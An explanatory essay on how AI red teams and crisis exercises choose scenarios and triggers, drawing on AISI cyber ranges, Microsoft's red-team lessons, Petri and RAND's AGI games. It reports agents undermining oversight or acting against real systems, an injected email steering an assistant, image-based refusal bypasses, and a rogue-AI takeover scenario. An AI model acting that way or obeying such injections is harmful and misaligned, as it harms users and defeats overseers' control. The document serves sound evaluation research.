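# How AI red-team and contingency exercises choose their scenarios and triggers

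## Exercises, scenarios and the two meanings of "trigger"

Organisations that build, regulate or depend on artificial intelligence (AI) prepare for trouble in three main ways. They attack AI systems to learn how the systems fail. They bring people together to rehearse a crisis. They also write plans, hire staff and buy equipment for possible emergencies. All of this work starts from a scenario, which is a described situation, with its assumptions, used to test a model, a plan or a group of people. A scenario set is all the scenarios used in one programme of tests or exercises.

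Exercise organisers have to choose their scenarios because far more things could go wrong than anyone has time to rehearse. GridEx, the largest security exercise for the North American power grid, takes place every two years. In November 2025, more than 370 organisations tested their emergency plans against its scenario of cyber and physical threats (American Public Power Association, 2025). Most of them probably didn't rehearse anything the organisers had left out.

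### What each activity tests

AI red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail or cause harm. NIST's *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, describes a structured search for flaws and vulnerabilities, often in a controlled environment and with the developers. Testers work from a threat model, an account of who or what could cause a harm, by which steps and with which capabilities. A tester who imagines a lone amateur will try different attacks from one who imagines a state hacking team, and will probably find different flaws.

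AI red teams usually test a model. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) criticises this as narrower than the original idea of red-teaming, which was an exercise in critical thinking. It argues that current practice concentrates on flaws in individual models and overlooks what emerges when models, users and their surroundings interact, and it proposes red-teaming the whole development lifecycle as well as the model. If the criticism is right, a team that tests only the model has ruled out many scenarios before writing any prompts.

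A tabletop exercise tests people and institutions through a facilitated discussion in which people in assigned roles respond to an unfolding scenario. *Exercise Descriptions*, from the US federal emergency agency FEMA, describes a more advanced kind in which a facilitator introduces problems one at a time, by written message, simulated telephone call or video, and the players work out a response from their existing plans and powers. A wargame also tests people, but the players usually face an opponent and their decisions change what happens next. FEMA's advanced tabletops also take the players' decisions into account, so the difference lies in how much of the next event the scriptwriter controls.

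*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes tabletop AI crisis exercises that open with an assumed cyberattack. Such exercises often concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most or all intellectual work at least as well as people, though definitions differ. They may also concern loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop them.

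Unlike the other activities, which produce test results, contingency planning produces instructions and capacity. A contingency plan is a plan for an event that may happen. A playbook is narrower and gives a written sequence of actions for a particular kind of crisis. A planning assumption is a statement that planners must treat as true before they can begin, for instance that repair crews can reach any substation within four hours. An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would force a major change in the plan. A signpost is an observable sign that an assumption is failing or that a particular future is approaching, such as crews missing the four-hour mark month after month.

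### An event that opens a scenario, a condition that starts a plan

Exercise designers and people who run emergency services use "trigger" to mean different things. In an exercise, the trigger event is something the scenario assumes has happened, and it starts the exercise. In a control room or a hospital, the trigger is an activation condition, which is an observable condition, set in advance, that puts a plan into effect.

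Both meanings can appear in one document. The Institute of Medicine's *Crisis Standards of Care* (2013), a planning toolkit for American health services, bases its discussions on two scenarios, one with a slow onset and one without notice. It also defines a trigger as a decision point, based on changes in available resources, at which care has to adapt. The chapter *Indicators and Triggers* gives a real case in which a disaster occurred without reaching such a decision point. In 2011 one storm system produced a tornado in Joplin, Missouri, and another in Minneapolis. Joplin's services began an emergency response at once. In Minneapolis no hospital or ambulance agency activated its disaster plan, because early reports indicated mostly minor injuries that normal operations could handle.

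The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, uses "trigger" in the second sense. The August 2023 version of its *Energy Emergency Alert Communications Matrix* has a column headed "Trigger" that lists the conditions for each step.

According to EnergyNow (2023), Level 1 of an energy emergency begins when reserves fall to 2,500 megawatts (MW) and controllers do not expect them to recover within 30 minutes. Level 2 begins at 2,000 MW, or when the grid's frequency stays below 59.91 hertz for 15 minutes. Reaching an emergency level opens up about 2,500 MW of resources that controllers may use only in an emergency, according to ERCOT's *2026 Energy Emergency Alert Overview*. The reserve thresholds are the same whether a hacker, a heatwave or a broken turbine caused the shortage.

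Eastmere Grid, an invented operator, wants to prepare for an attack carried out with AI. Its exercise opens at six on a January evening. The facilitator announces that an attacker's AI agents have found a flaw in the remote-control software of fourteen substations and cut off 2,900 MW of generation. The attack is the trigger event, and nobody in the room has to detect it or find it likely.

Eastmere also has an emergency plan, with an activation condition copied from the Texan one. The plan starts when reserves fall below 2,500 MW and are not expected to recover within 30 minutes. On the evening in the script, the attack happens and reserves drop from 6,000 MW to 3,100 MW, which is still too high to start the plan. The following August, a heatwave lowers reserves to 2,400 MW and the plan starts, although there has been no attack.

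A badly chosen trigger event leads Eastmere to rehearse the wrong crisis. Even if its plan is right, a badly chosen activation condition may cause Eastmere to start it too late or when it isn't needed.

### From purpose to standing capacity

Eight steps lead from a sponsor's decision to hold an exercise to the equipment in a warehouse, and a choice at any step can distort the ones that follow.

1. Purpose. The *HSEEP Manual* (2020), the US doctrine for emergency exercises, has planners settle purpose, scope and objectives before they write a scenario. It lists grant requirements among the things that determine the purpose, so a funder's conditions can fix the subject before anyone has weighed the risks.

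2. The pool of possible shocks. Under the same doctrine, threats come from formal risk assessments. An event that nobody wrote into the assessment is unlikely to reach an exercise.

3. Selection. MRO's *GridEx VIII* describes a kit for small utilities, which pick ready-made cyber and physical events that suit their systems and leave out the rest. Picking what is familiar or easy to stage invites selection bias, an error that arises because the cases examined differ systematically from the cases that matter.

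4. The trigger event. The chosen shock now gets a date, a size and perhaps a culprit, and details that the writers added for realism can push players towards responses that depend on those details.

5. Play or test. In many wargames a "white cell" of non-players takes in the players' orders and sets up the next round, and its rulings can produce a result that readers later credit to the event.

6. Findings. The North American grid regulator published its lessons from the November 2025 GridEx on 2 March 2026, with recommendations for industry and government, as the American Public Power Association noted. Authors of such reports can present what one scenario demanded as though any crisis would demand it.

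7. The plan. Planners may copy the scenario's facts into the plan as planning assumptions, or they may ignore the findings altogether. Dougherty, in *It's Time to Rethink Our Wargames*, recalls that pandemic games held before COVID-19 often anticipated both the events and the policy hurdles, and yet did not guide the response.

8. Standing capacity: the staff, equipment and stocks that exist before an emergency. For an armed service the equivalent is force structure, the number and kinds of units, people and equipment it keeps. Spending at this link can lock in one scenario's needs long after planners have stopped believing in the scenario.

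Past exercises also influence the choice of later ones. Under the *HSEEP Manual*, each exercise ends in an after-action report and an improvement plan, which help set the priorities for later exercises. An event that no one exercises generates no corrective actions, so there is one less reason to include it the following year. Real incidents and new risk assessments also shape the priorities, but an organisation that has had no incident and rarely revises its assessments could keep leaving out the same events for a long time.

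### Exploring, training, testing a plan, justifying money

Howard Foard, who directs wargames and exercises at the technology company Booz Allen, told the trade outlet IT Brew that when clients request a tabletop exercise, he asks why they want one. The script depends on the answer. A technical team's objective might be to practise documented procedures and notice where people improvise, while executives might need to decide whether to pay a ransom.

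In *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming* (2023), Goldblum and Reddie sort wargames into teaching, exploration and analysis, and complain that people confuse exploration with analysis. For preparedness work, it helps to divide exercises slightly differently, into those that explore a problem, train people, test a plan or justify spending.

An exploratory scenario should be unfamiliar, and it can leave the cause open. Elizabeth Bartels, in War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* (2016), argues that games work best early, while the nature of a problem is still unclear, and that sponsors should use them to learn rather than to prove things. She advises sponsors who want a number to choose another method. Exploration can also lead to severe scenarios, as it does in GridEx. "We actually do try to break the grid," one organiser says in ASIS International's *GridEx planning*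 (2024), explaining that the aim is to raise hard questions about communication, incident response and government. That seems sensible, but because the organisers set out to break the grid, its failure in the exercise is no evidence of how easily the real one would break.

Training calls for milder scenarios. Eastmere's new controllers should probably practise with the loss of one substation before the loss of fourteen, and they should repeat the same problem often enough to get good at it. A scenario that every trainee eventually handles is successful training, but it reveals little about where the plan would fail.

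To test a plan, a scenario has to activate it and then challenge the assumptions it depends on. Eastmere's January script does neither, because reserves stop at 3,100 MW and the emergency plan never begins. The script is useless as a test of that plan, but it is rather good as exploration because it reveals a serious attack for which Eastmere has no activation condition.

An exercise can also serve to justify a system that the sponsor already wants, though sponsors are unlikely to say so. A department can choose a scenario that calls for that system. Goldblum and Reddie warn that, in the worst case, adjudicators could steer a game towards an outcome that the sponsor fixed beforehand to justify a programme. Bartels points to contractors who want to please their clients, and to in-house designers under pressure to support a "party line". She recommends publishing the design along with the findings,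 so that others can check the logic. These warnings come from people who know the field and show that sponsors and designers have a motive and an opportunity, but without a count of cases we can't tell how often this happens. An exercise built to recommend a system adds no support for buying it, though the system may still be worth buying.

### Changing the event and holding the rest fixed

To test how much an exercise's recommendations depend on the assumed trigger event, one could change the event, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the recommendations change.

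Most exercises cannot show how the opening event affects the outcome. Goldblum and Reddie point out that organisers generally play a traditional wargame only once, so they have no control case to compare it with. They propose treating the game as an experiment by running it at least twice, changing one variable, assigning players to the versions at random, and repeating until chance is an unlikely explanation of the difference. To learn whether hypersonic weapons make war more likely, for instance, analysts would run one set of games in which players have the weapons and one in which they don't. Goldblum, Reddie and their colleagues built a game called SIGNAL, in which researchers vary the military capabilities each player starts with. They found some support for the theory that low-yield nuclear weapons make nuclear use more likely. That experiment varied a weapon, but the same design can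 be used to test an opening event.

Eastmere could recruit twenty teams and randomly assign ten of them to the AI attack scenario. The other ten would learn that a faulty software update had opened the same breakers at the same hour, with the same loss of 2,900 MW. Suppose both groups ask for radios that work without the internet, but only the first asks for a unit to identify attackers. The radios are then a candidate for a no-regret measure, an action judged worth taking whichever of the considered events occurs. The unit may also be worth its cost, but the case for it depends on how likely an attack is. The exercise can't help estimate that likelihood because the attack was part of its premise.

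Some changes in the recommendations are trivial, such as dropping the search for a perpetrator when the event is a storm. The important questions are how much of the list changes and whether the sponsor later treats the changed part as suitable for any crisis. Two teams given the same event will also disagree, so a difference between events counts only if it is larger than the ordinary difference between teams. It is also hard to change only the event, because a new cause tends to bring a new speed, a new scale and someone new to blame. Goldblum and Reddie concede that strict control can make a game less realistic and limit the players' freedom.

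It may not be a problem for an exploratory game if the recommendations do change with the event. The Hoover Institution, which is building an open archive of wargames, holds that games do not predict what will happen in a crisis and are mainly valuable for explaining the choices that lead to an outcome. On that view, an exploratory game is serving its purpose when players respond differently to different events. This seems right for exploration, but it doesn't help a budget office that receives the recommendations without the event that produced them.

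Researchers could run the same experiment on red-teaming. They would give two equally skilled teams the same AI system and the same number of hours but different threat models, then compare the flaws each team finds.

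## How AI red teams decide what to test

The field has no settled method for writing a red team's threat models. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, reviewed industry cases and the research literature and found that even the meaning of "red-teaming" was unclear. They thought the term was useful as a broad label, but warned that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater".

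A red team makes six decisions to turn a concern into a test. It chooses a harm, writes a threat model, looks for the step where AI would help an attacker most, builds a task that stands in for that step, and decides which tools and safeguards the model will have and what counts as success. Teams don't always work in that order, and teams testing for accidents have no attacker to consider.

### Who picks the harms

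Microsoft's red team starts from a possible harm and works backwards to the ways an attacker might cause it. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that this makes findings more likely to concern real risks than starting from a type of attack. The team chooses among harms by asking what the system can do and where people will use it. A small model that can't read base64, which encodes text as letters and digits, doesn't need testing for malicious instructions written that way. The same model carries more risk when it summarises patient records than when it helps someone write stories. The team defines its categories of harmful content with Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, under a company standard, so the categories partly reflect company policy.

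For the most capable models on the EU market, part of the list of what to test is public. In July 2025 the European Commission released the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code's Safety and Security chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test their models. The Code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove compliance, according to the *Code of Practice Explorer*, an online guide from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk.

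Every company that signs the chapter must assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks and accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. The full text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting and took comments from developers, civil society and other experts over several rounds. The chapter justifies these four risks by their type, nature and sources, and by "international approaches", which could also support a longer list. The appendix that lists the four also mentions major accidents, threats to infrastructure and concentration of power, but only as examples for developers to draw on when they look for further risks.

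A further risk counts as "systemic" under the Code only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A harm that older models cause just as easily may not qualify, however common it is. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a system doesn't have to be state of the art to do damage. They tested an image generator for gender bias and examined how chatbots answer people in distress, and neither test involved an attacker. They write that most AI safety research assumes hostile intent, although harmful content is probably worse when a user triggers it by accident.

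### From the harm to one step of it

Microsoft's red team uses threat models with five parts: the system, the actor, the actor's methods, the weakness that lets them work, and the impact. In one of its examples, the system is an assistant that summarises a user's emails. A scammer sends an email containing a hidden instruction, the assistant treats it as a command, and the user receives a malicious link. If the actor were a careless colleague, the team would have no hidden instruction to test for and might instead check whether the assistant leaves a deadline out of its summary.

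Anthropic, the developer of Claude, also maps actors, routes and harms. According to a comparison of developers by the Future of Life Institute (2025), the company does this to judge whether a model is approaching a capability threshold, a level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards. It then maps how an adversary could misuse the model once the public has access, and a third stage deals with security.

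Under the EU Code, developers write "appropriate" scenarios for each risk they have identified, and they decide how many to write and in how much detail. They must then build on those scenarios to model the ways the risk could become real. Testers must use state-of-the-art techniques to draw out a model's abilities, and must at least match the skill of the misusers in the scenario. A scenario about a state hacking team therefore requires more skilled testers than one about a lone amateur.

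Scenarios can also affect whether outsiders test the model. Under the Code, a developer may skip independent evaluation of a risk if the new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an older one. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, there must be no known difference that materially raises the risk, and the developer must not reasonably foresee a materially different scenario. A developer that foresees fewer scenarios can meet the last condition more easily. The Code partly makes up for this by also requiring open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour.

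Developers can adapt published examples instead of writing their own framework from scratch. METR (2025), a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an example safety framework based mainly on the Code. An earlier METR template offers sample wording for risks, scenarios and evaluations. The template's example of an unacceptable cyber risk begins with a model that can carry out attacks autonomously. A developer who used only that wording could miss a model that can't complete an attack alone but makes a human hacker much faster. If many developers used the same template, they would probably share the same gaps.

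The team still has to find the step at which AI would make the most difference. Eastmere Grid, the invented operator, might picture an amateur who has to do four things in a row: get into the office network, steal an administrator's password, cross into the control network and send the breakers a valid command. Suppose the chances of success at each step, given success at the earlier ones, are 50%, 40%, 5% and 50%. The whole attack works 0.5% of the time. An AI system that raises the chance of stealing the password from 40% to 80% doubles the overall chance to 1%, while one that raises the chance of crossing between the networks from 5% to 50% increases it tenfold, from 0.5% to 5%.

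Eastmere should therefore test the crossing first, provided AI can plausibly help there and the attacker has no easier route. These numbers are made up, and a real team would probably have to rely on experts' guesses. But the reasoning fits the wording of the Code, under which cyber and weapons risks include "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for malicious actors.

The task that stands in for the step can be narrow or broad. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses both kinds. In its narrow "capture-the-flag" tasks, a model has to exploit a weakness in a target system and retrieve hidden text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* notes that even the expert-level versions test skills in isolation, whereas a real attack may require dozens of steps across many machines. Eastmere could use a narrow task to learn whether a model can cross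 between networks, but not whether it would reach that point in a real attack.

### Tools, safeguards and success

The choice of tools can change which model looks most dangerous. The technology company Booz Allen gave each model it tested an attacker's machine but no supporting software, to measure what the models could do alone. Only Anthropic's Claude Mythos completed the attack. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* reports that the ranking no longer held once some inexpensive software was added. Attackers can add software too, so a test without it is a poor guide to what they could do, though it may be a fair way to compare the models themselves.

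Computing budgets have a similar effect. On its narrow cyber tasks, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the limit keeps results comparable over time but understates what the models can do.

Realistic tools can also be dangerous. AISI gave agents internet access in a cyber evaluation because a real attacker would have it, and in a small number of runs the agents acted against real systems. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), has since tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed how it designs evaluations. The tests are presumably safer now, but an agent with restricted internet access is less like a real attacker.

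The EU Code calls for tests with a model's safeguards off, which measure what the model could do for someone who got around them, and tests with the safeguards on, which measure how hard they are to get around. The second kind depends heavily on which methods the testers think to try. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a model that accepts both text and images usually refused typed requests for illegal content but often complied when they laid the same kind of instruction over an image. In another operation, they found a flaw in an AI application's outdated video-processing component that a test of the model alone would have missed.

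Success is easiest to define when a computer can check it. Booz Allen scored what it could verify in the network logs and ignored the models' own claims. Harmful speech is harder to judge because people disagree about what counts as harmful. Bullwinkel and colleagues use AI models to judge simple matters, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but turn to human experts for medicine, cybersecurity and weapons. For the gender-bias test, they generated 50 images from each prompt and labelled them by hand.

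### "The Last Ones": 32 steps and no defenders

A single scenario can settle much of a test in advance, as in AISI's simulated network attack "The Last Ones". It runs on a cyber range, an artificial computer network built for practising attacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a range of about 20 machines across four subnets, or sections of network. AISI estimates a human expert would need around 20 hours to complete all 32 steps of the attack.

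The model plays an attacker trying to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. It has to survey the network, exploit weaknesses, steal passwords, move from machine to machine and work out how unfamiliar programs function. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a scoring system that groups these steps into nine milestones, so a model earns credit for partial progress. The model works in a simple loop with standard hacking tools and up to 100 million tokens, and software condenses the earlier parts of the run so that the model can keep going.

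The trigger event in AISI's scenario is a successful break-in, so the exercise starts with the attacker already inside the network. AISI planted the vulnerabilities, guaranteeing an attack route. There are no defenders or defensive tools, and the model is not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. It has explicit instructions to attack. A score on the range therefore measures the model's ability to attack, and only a separate test can show whether a public version would refuse.

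In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished 6 times out of 10 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished 3 times. On those counts alone, the newer version of Mythos Preview might be no better than the old one, because at 95% confidence, 3 successes in 10 are compatible with a true rate of 7% to 65%, and 6 in 10 with 26% to 88%.

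A second range, "Cooling Tower", provides better evidence of improvement. It tests attacks on operational technology, the equipment that controls physical machinery, so it would be more relevant to a company like Eastmere. The earlier version of Mythos Preview never completed the range, while the newer one completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI noted in April that the earlier failure showed little about attacks on industrial equipment, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office-network part of the range. The scenario is a chain, so the model never reached the later steps.

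AISI had the same difficulty in July with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. One of them, GLM-5.2, matched Claude Opus 4.6 on "The Last Ones" up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell from the run whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan, and the two explanations call for different follow-up tests.

AISI concluded from the April results that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one. If defenders had a 1% chance of noticing and stopping the attack at each of the 32 steps, the attacker would get through all of them undetected 72% of the time. At 5% per step, the figure falls to 19%. "The Last Ones" would produce the same score in either case because it has no defenders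 watching for attacks. Real detection chances wouldn't be equal or independent, and a model that knew about the defenders might behave more quietly. AISI would have to add defenders to the range to find out how the model would fare against them.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on a harder cyber range with stronger security controls and no attack path planted by its designers. With their cyber safeguards disabled, the two OpenAI models in the title solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, although AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. These results rebut the objection that models succeed on ranges only because the designers left a path for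 them.

The objection about defenders still applies, because Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no security team or incident response, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had switched off one of Windows' security features because it worked badly in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models pose as insiders and skip breaking into the outer machines. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result was no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The lack of defenders in the test is little reassurance for a company that doesn't monitor its network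 at night.

### Tests that start from written instructions

Cyber ranges take a long time to build. AISI spent five months building one called Zero Energy. To test for behaviour such as deception, red teams can now describe a situation in a few sentences and have one AI model simulate it for the model being tested.

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced a free tool that works this way. A researcher writes a "seed instruction" in ordinary language, and an "auditor" model acts out the scenario with the model being tested. The auditor can send messages, invent tools, fake their results, and rewind the conversation to try another approach. A "judge" model then scores the transcript on several scales, and the researchers revise their scenarios. In the first release, Anthropic ran 111 seed instructions on 14 models and found deception, cooperation with harmful requests, and attempts to undermine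 oversight.

Eastmere might write a seed like this: "The target manages our maintenance queue. Let it discover that a supervisor has faked an inspection, then have a regulator ask about it." The auditor would make up the supervisor, the records and the regulator's emails. The test might reveal something Eastmere hadn't thought of, perhaps that the target deletes the false record to tidy up. It is unlikely to reveal how the target treats a frightened customer during a blackout, because nothing in the seed suggests that situation.

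The judge's scales also limit what the tests can detect. If no scale covers careless deletion, the transcript could get a harmless score, and Eastmere would learn of the problem only if someone read the transcript. Revising the scenarios can help, but researchers may favor areas that have already produced interesting failures and neglect the others.

Petri has been part of the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Anthropic, which has handed the tool over to Meridian Labs. The current version, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, is a collaboration with AISI's Red Team and comes with more than 170 seeds. Users can run all of them, pick some or write their own. More seeds mean more kinds of situation, but their number alone doesn't show what share of real use they cover. IT Brief New Zealand describes a link with another tool, Bloom, for examining a single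 behaviour in more depth. It also raises the problem that a model may detect that it is in a test and behave differently, which extra seeds can't fix.

### What 300 clean runs are worth

Suppose Eastmere tests an AI assistant for its control room 300 times and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For large *n* this is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. With 300 runs, the bound is about 1%.

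A few failed runs are only limited evidence that a model can't complete a task. If a model fails to complete a cyber range in ten attempts, its true chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 26%.

Eastmere's 1% applies only to the kinds of situation it sampled. If 10% of the assistant's real use lies outside them, the tests provide no information about that 10%, and the assistant could fail every time there. The bound on the overall failure rate is then 0.9 × 1% + 10% = 10.9%.

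That figure is an upper limit, reached only if the assistant fails in every untested situation, which hardly anyone would expect. Eastmere may have good reasons to believe the true figure is lower, for example that the untested situations resemble the tested ones. But it would then be relying on a resemblance that the 300 runs did not test.

Running more tests of the same kind barely helps. With 3,000 clean runs, the bound falls only from 10.9% to 10.1%. If Eastmere instead spread 300 runs over a wider range of situations, covering 98% of real use, and found no failures, the bound would be just under 3%.

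Runs in automated tests also may not be independent. Ten runs from each of 170 seeds make 1,700 runs, which would give a bound on the failure rate of about 0.18% if all the runs were independent. If runs from the same seed tend to pass or fail together, Eastmere has closer to 170 independent trials and a bound of about 1.8%. Even the higher bound assumes that the seeds are a random sample of real use, but researchers don't choose them at random. The judge can also miss failures. If it catches only 80% of them, a bound of 1% becomes 1.25%.

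All of this assumes ordinary users, but an attacker will deliberately look for the untested tenth of situations. Even in the tested situations, if the system fails 1% of the time, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

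## How AI crisis games choose their trigger event

Designers of AI crisis games have few chances to correct a bad choice of trigger event. Each game takes up an afternoon of busy people's time, so they get one trigger per session and perhaps a handful of sessions. An automated red team can run hundreds of scenarios in a batch and add more the following week.

RAND, a US research organisation, runs a series of simulations called "Day After AGI". RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports that its centre for the geopolitics of AGI has run "hundreds" of simulations for policymakers, companies, academics and foreign partners. An earlier overview by RAND's Rich Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players for each two-hour run. Girven describes the aim as preparedness rather than prediction.

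### Two hours and two turns

The standard game needs 10 to 16 players and no preparation. The players usually act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president in a security crisis. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. An expert briefs the players on the crisis and they recommend a response. In the second turn the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and they respond again. The facilitator then asks them to judge their decisions with hindsight. Some sessions also include "backcasting", in which players consider what could have prevented the crisis or reduced its effects.

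In their report on a scenario called Robot Insurgency, Smith and colleagues explain that RAND kept the format short so it could repeat each game with many kinds of people. Nobody knows what form AGI would take, and people from different backgrounds might notice problems that a group of specialists would miss. But two turns leave room for only one twist, and the game ends before the players can find out whether their response would have worked.

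Each scenario must be both "an acute crisis for U.S. national or economic security" and a signpost on the way to a future that AI has transformed. A heatwave that drains Eastmere Grid's reserves would meet only the first requirement, because it has nothing to do with AI. A steady fall in demand for junior programmers might meet the second, but it is too gradual to be an acute crisis. Slow changes can still be part of a game if they lead to something sudden. In RAND's Societal Warfare scenario, for example, job losses caused by AI are one of the grievances that China exploits before the crisis turns violent.

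The games are set 12 to 18 months in the future. Apart from any changes written into the scenario, players have to assume that technology and geopolitics have not changed significantly and that known vulnerabilities are about as serious as they are now. This greatly reduces the explanation needed and lets officials use what they already know about their departments. It also means that the gaps they find are in the government as it currently exists.

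The assumption is harder to accept for AI than for most subjects. Someone who played in spring 2025 under the 12-to-18-month rule had to imagine roughly spring to autumn 2026. By April 2026, AISI had reported the first complete run of its simulated attack, "The Last Ones". Better AI may help defenders as well as attackers, but the scriptwriter can upgrade the attackers and leave the defenders with today's tools. Some of the weaknesses players notice may come from that imbalance. As a partial remedy, Smith and colleagues suggest that later runs give players a fast way to identify the attacker, or infrastructure that the government has already invested in protecting.

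### Robot Insurgency

Robot Insurgency opens with a huge cyberattack on the United States. The attack has hit autonomous vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power, and 26 people are dead in Los Angeles. A fictional intelligence assessment reports similar attacks around the world. Nobody has established who is responsible, but the players must advise the president, and their options include military action against states that may have been involved.

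In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that the attackers were AI agents outside anyone's control. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

This revelation probably doesn't completely surprise the players. In the outline of the first turn, the government is already considering whether to shut down digital systems "to contain AI agents", so the agents are suspects from the start. The second briefing establishes who was responsible and makes the situation much worse.

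Smith and colleagues chose this story because they wanted to study how the government should prepare for large cyberattacks by AI agents, whether a state controls those agents or nobody does. People who discuss the national security risks of advanced AI regularly bring up both AI-enabled cyberattacks and loss of control. The two are connected because a rogue agent would have to act through computer systems, at least at first, so one scenario could produce ideas useful for both. The team then chose to "lean into" loss of control. It was unclear how the risk might manifest, but the team thought it was worth addressing because people often describe its potential size as very large.

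These are good reasons to run some games about loss of control, but they don't show how many to run compared with games about other risks. How often people discuss a risk is a poor measure of how likely it is, especially since publishing a game about it can prompt more discussion. A very large loss can justify attention even when its probability is unknown, but this applies to several other disasters too.

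The reasons also don't explain why loss of control should look like this. The team admits that nobody knows what form it would take, but a game needs a specific one, and this one is sudden, lethal and visible everywhere at once. An agent that copied itself onto a few thousand servers and did nothing noticeable for a year would also be outside human control. That scenario might be more useful to rehearse, because there would still be time to act, but it would be hard to present as an acute crisis until somebody found the agent.

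Combining the two risks saves time, but it means every group learns in the second turn that a rogue AI was behind the attack, rather than China or a terrorist organisation. The first turn shows how players behave when they don't know who attacked them, and the second shows how they respond to rogue AI, but neither shows what they would do if they knew a state was responsible. RAND could keep the first turn and randomly assign groups different culprits in the second.

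RAND played the scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Between runs, the team made small changes to the scenario and the courses of action it offered, to sharpen the discussion. Smith and colleagues mention these changes in a footnote but do not say what they were.

The players changed much more between runs. Of the 50 people who took part in the four runs, 33 were analysts from RAND or other research organisations and 17 were current or former government principals or staff. The third group had 11 analysts, nine of them junior, and one person with government experience. The fourth had 11 people from government and no analysts. If those two groups disagreed, the cause might be their experience, the revised script or chance. RAND got the broad range of players it wanted, but the runs are not repetitions of one experiment.

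The team first looked for officials in offices that deal with AI policy, then widened the search to national security agencies whose work AGI might affect. It then added policymakers who had shown an interest in AI and people recommended by invitees or RAND's own experts. This seems a sensible way to recruit informed participants, but it probably leaves out many officials who think AGI is a distraction, some of whom would be involved in a real crisis.

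RAND started the project itself and paid for it from its own income and from gifts by donors including Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, who have both long funded work on catastrophic risks from AI. RAND says donors have no influence over findings or recommendations, and Smith and colleagues describe the focus on loss of control as the research team's own choice.

### A rival's plan, a leaked virus and a misused model

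*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a scenario triggered by news rather than an attack, and the players have to decide how far to believe it. US intelligence first reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company claims to have crossed a threshold that amounts to AGI and asks the government for direct support. In Girven's summary of the same scenario, China announces the programme. This difference could matter because players might suspect that a public announcement is a bluff or that an intelligence report is wrong.

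*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen et al., 2026) reports on games about people who misuse AI to create biological threats. But the pandemic in the scenario begins with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus, while several states and other groups are racing to acquire similar weapons.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, chose a different cause for a tabletop exercise it held with the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. In *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe*, O'Prey and Teran describe a pandemic of more than 850 million cases and 60 million deaths, which an extremist group causes deliberately with a virus it engineered using AI. Both exercises involve AI, a new virus and a pandemic, but scriptwriters can change what players discuss by changing the cause. An accident directs attention to laboratories and their safety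 rules, while a deliberate attack directs it to catching the people responsible.

RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes a scenario in which a hostile state causes the crisis. China runs an influence campaign that plays on Americans' anger about lost jobs and fears about AI safety, and the campaign then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure.

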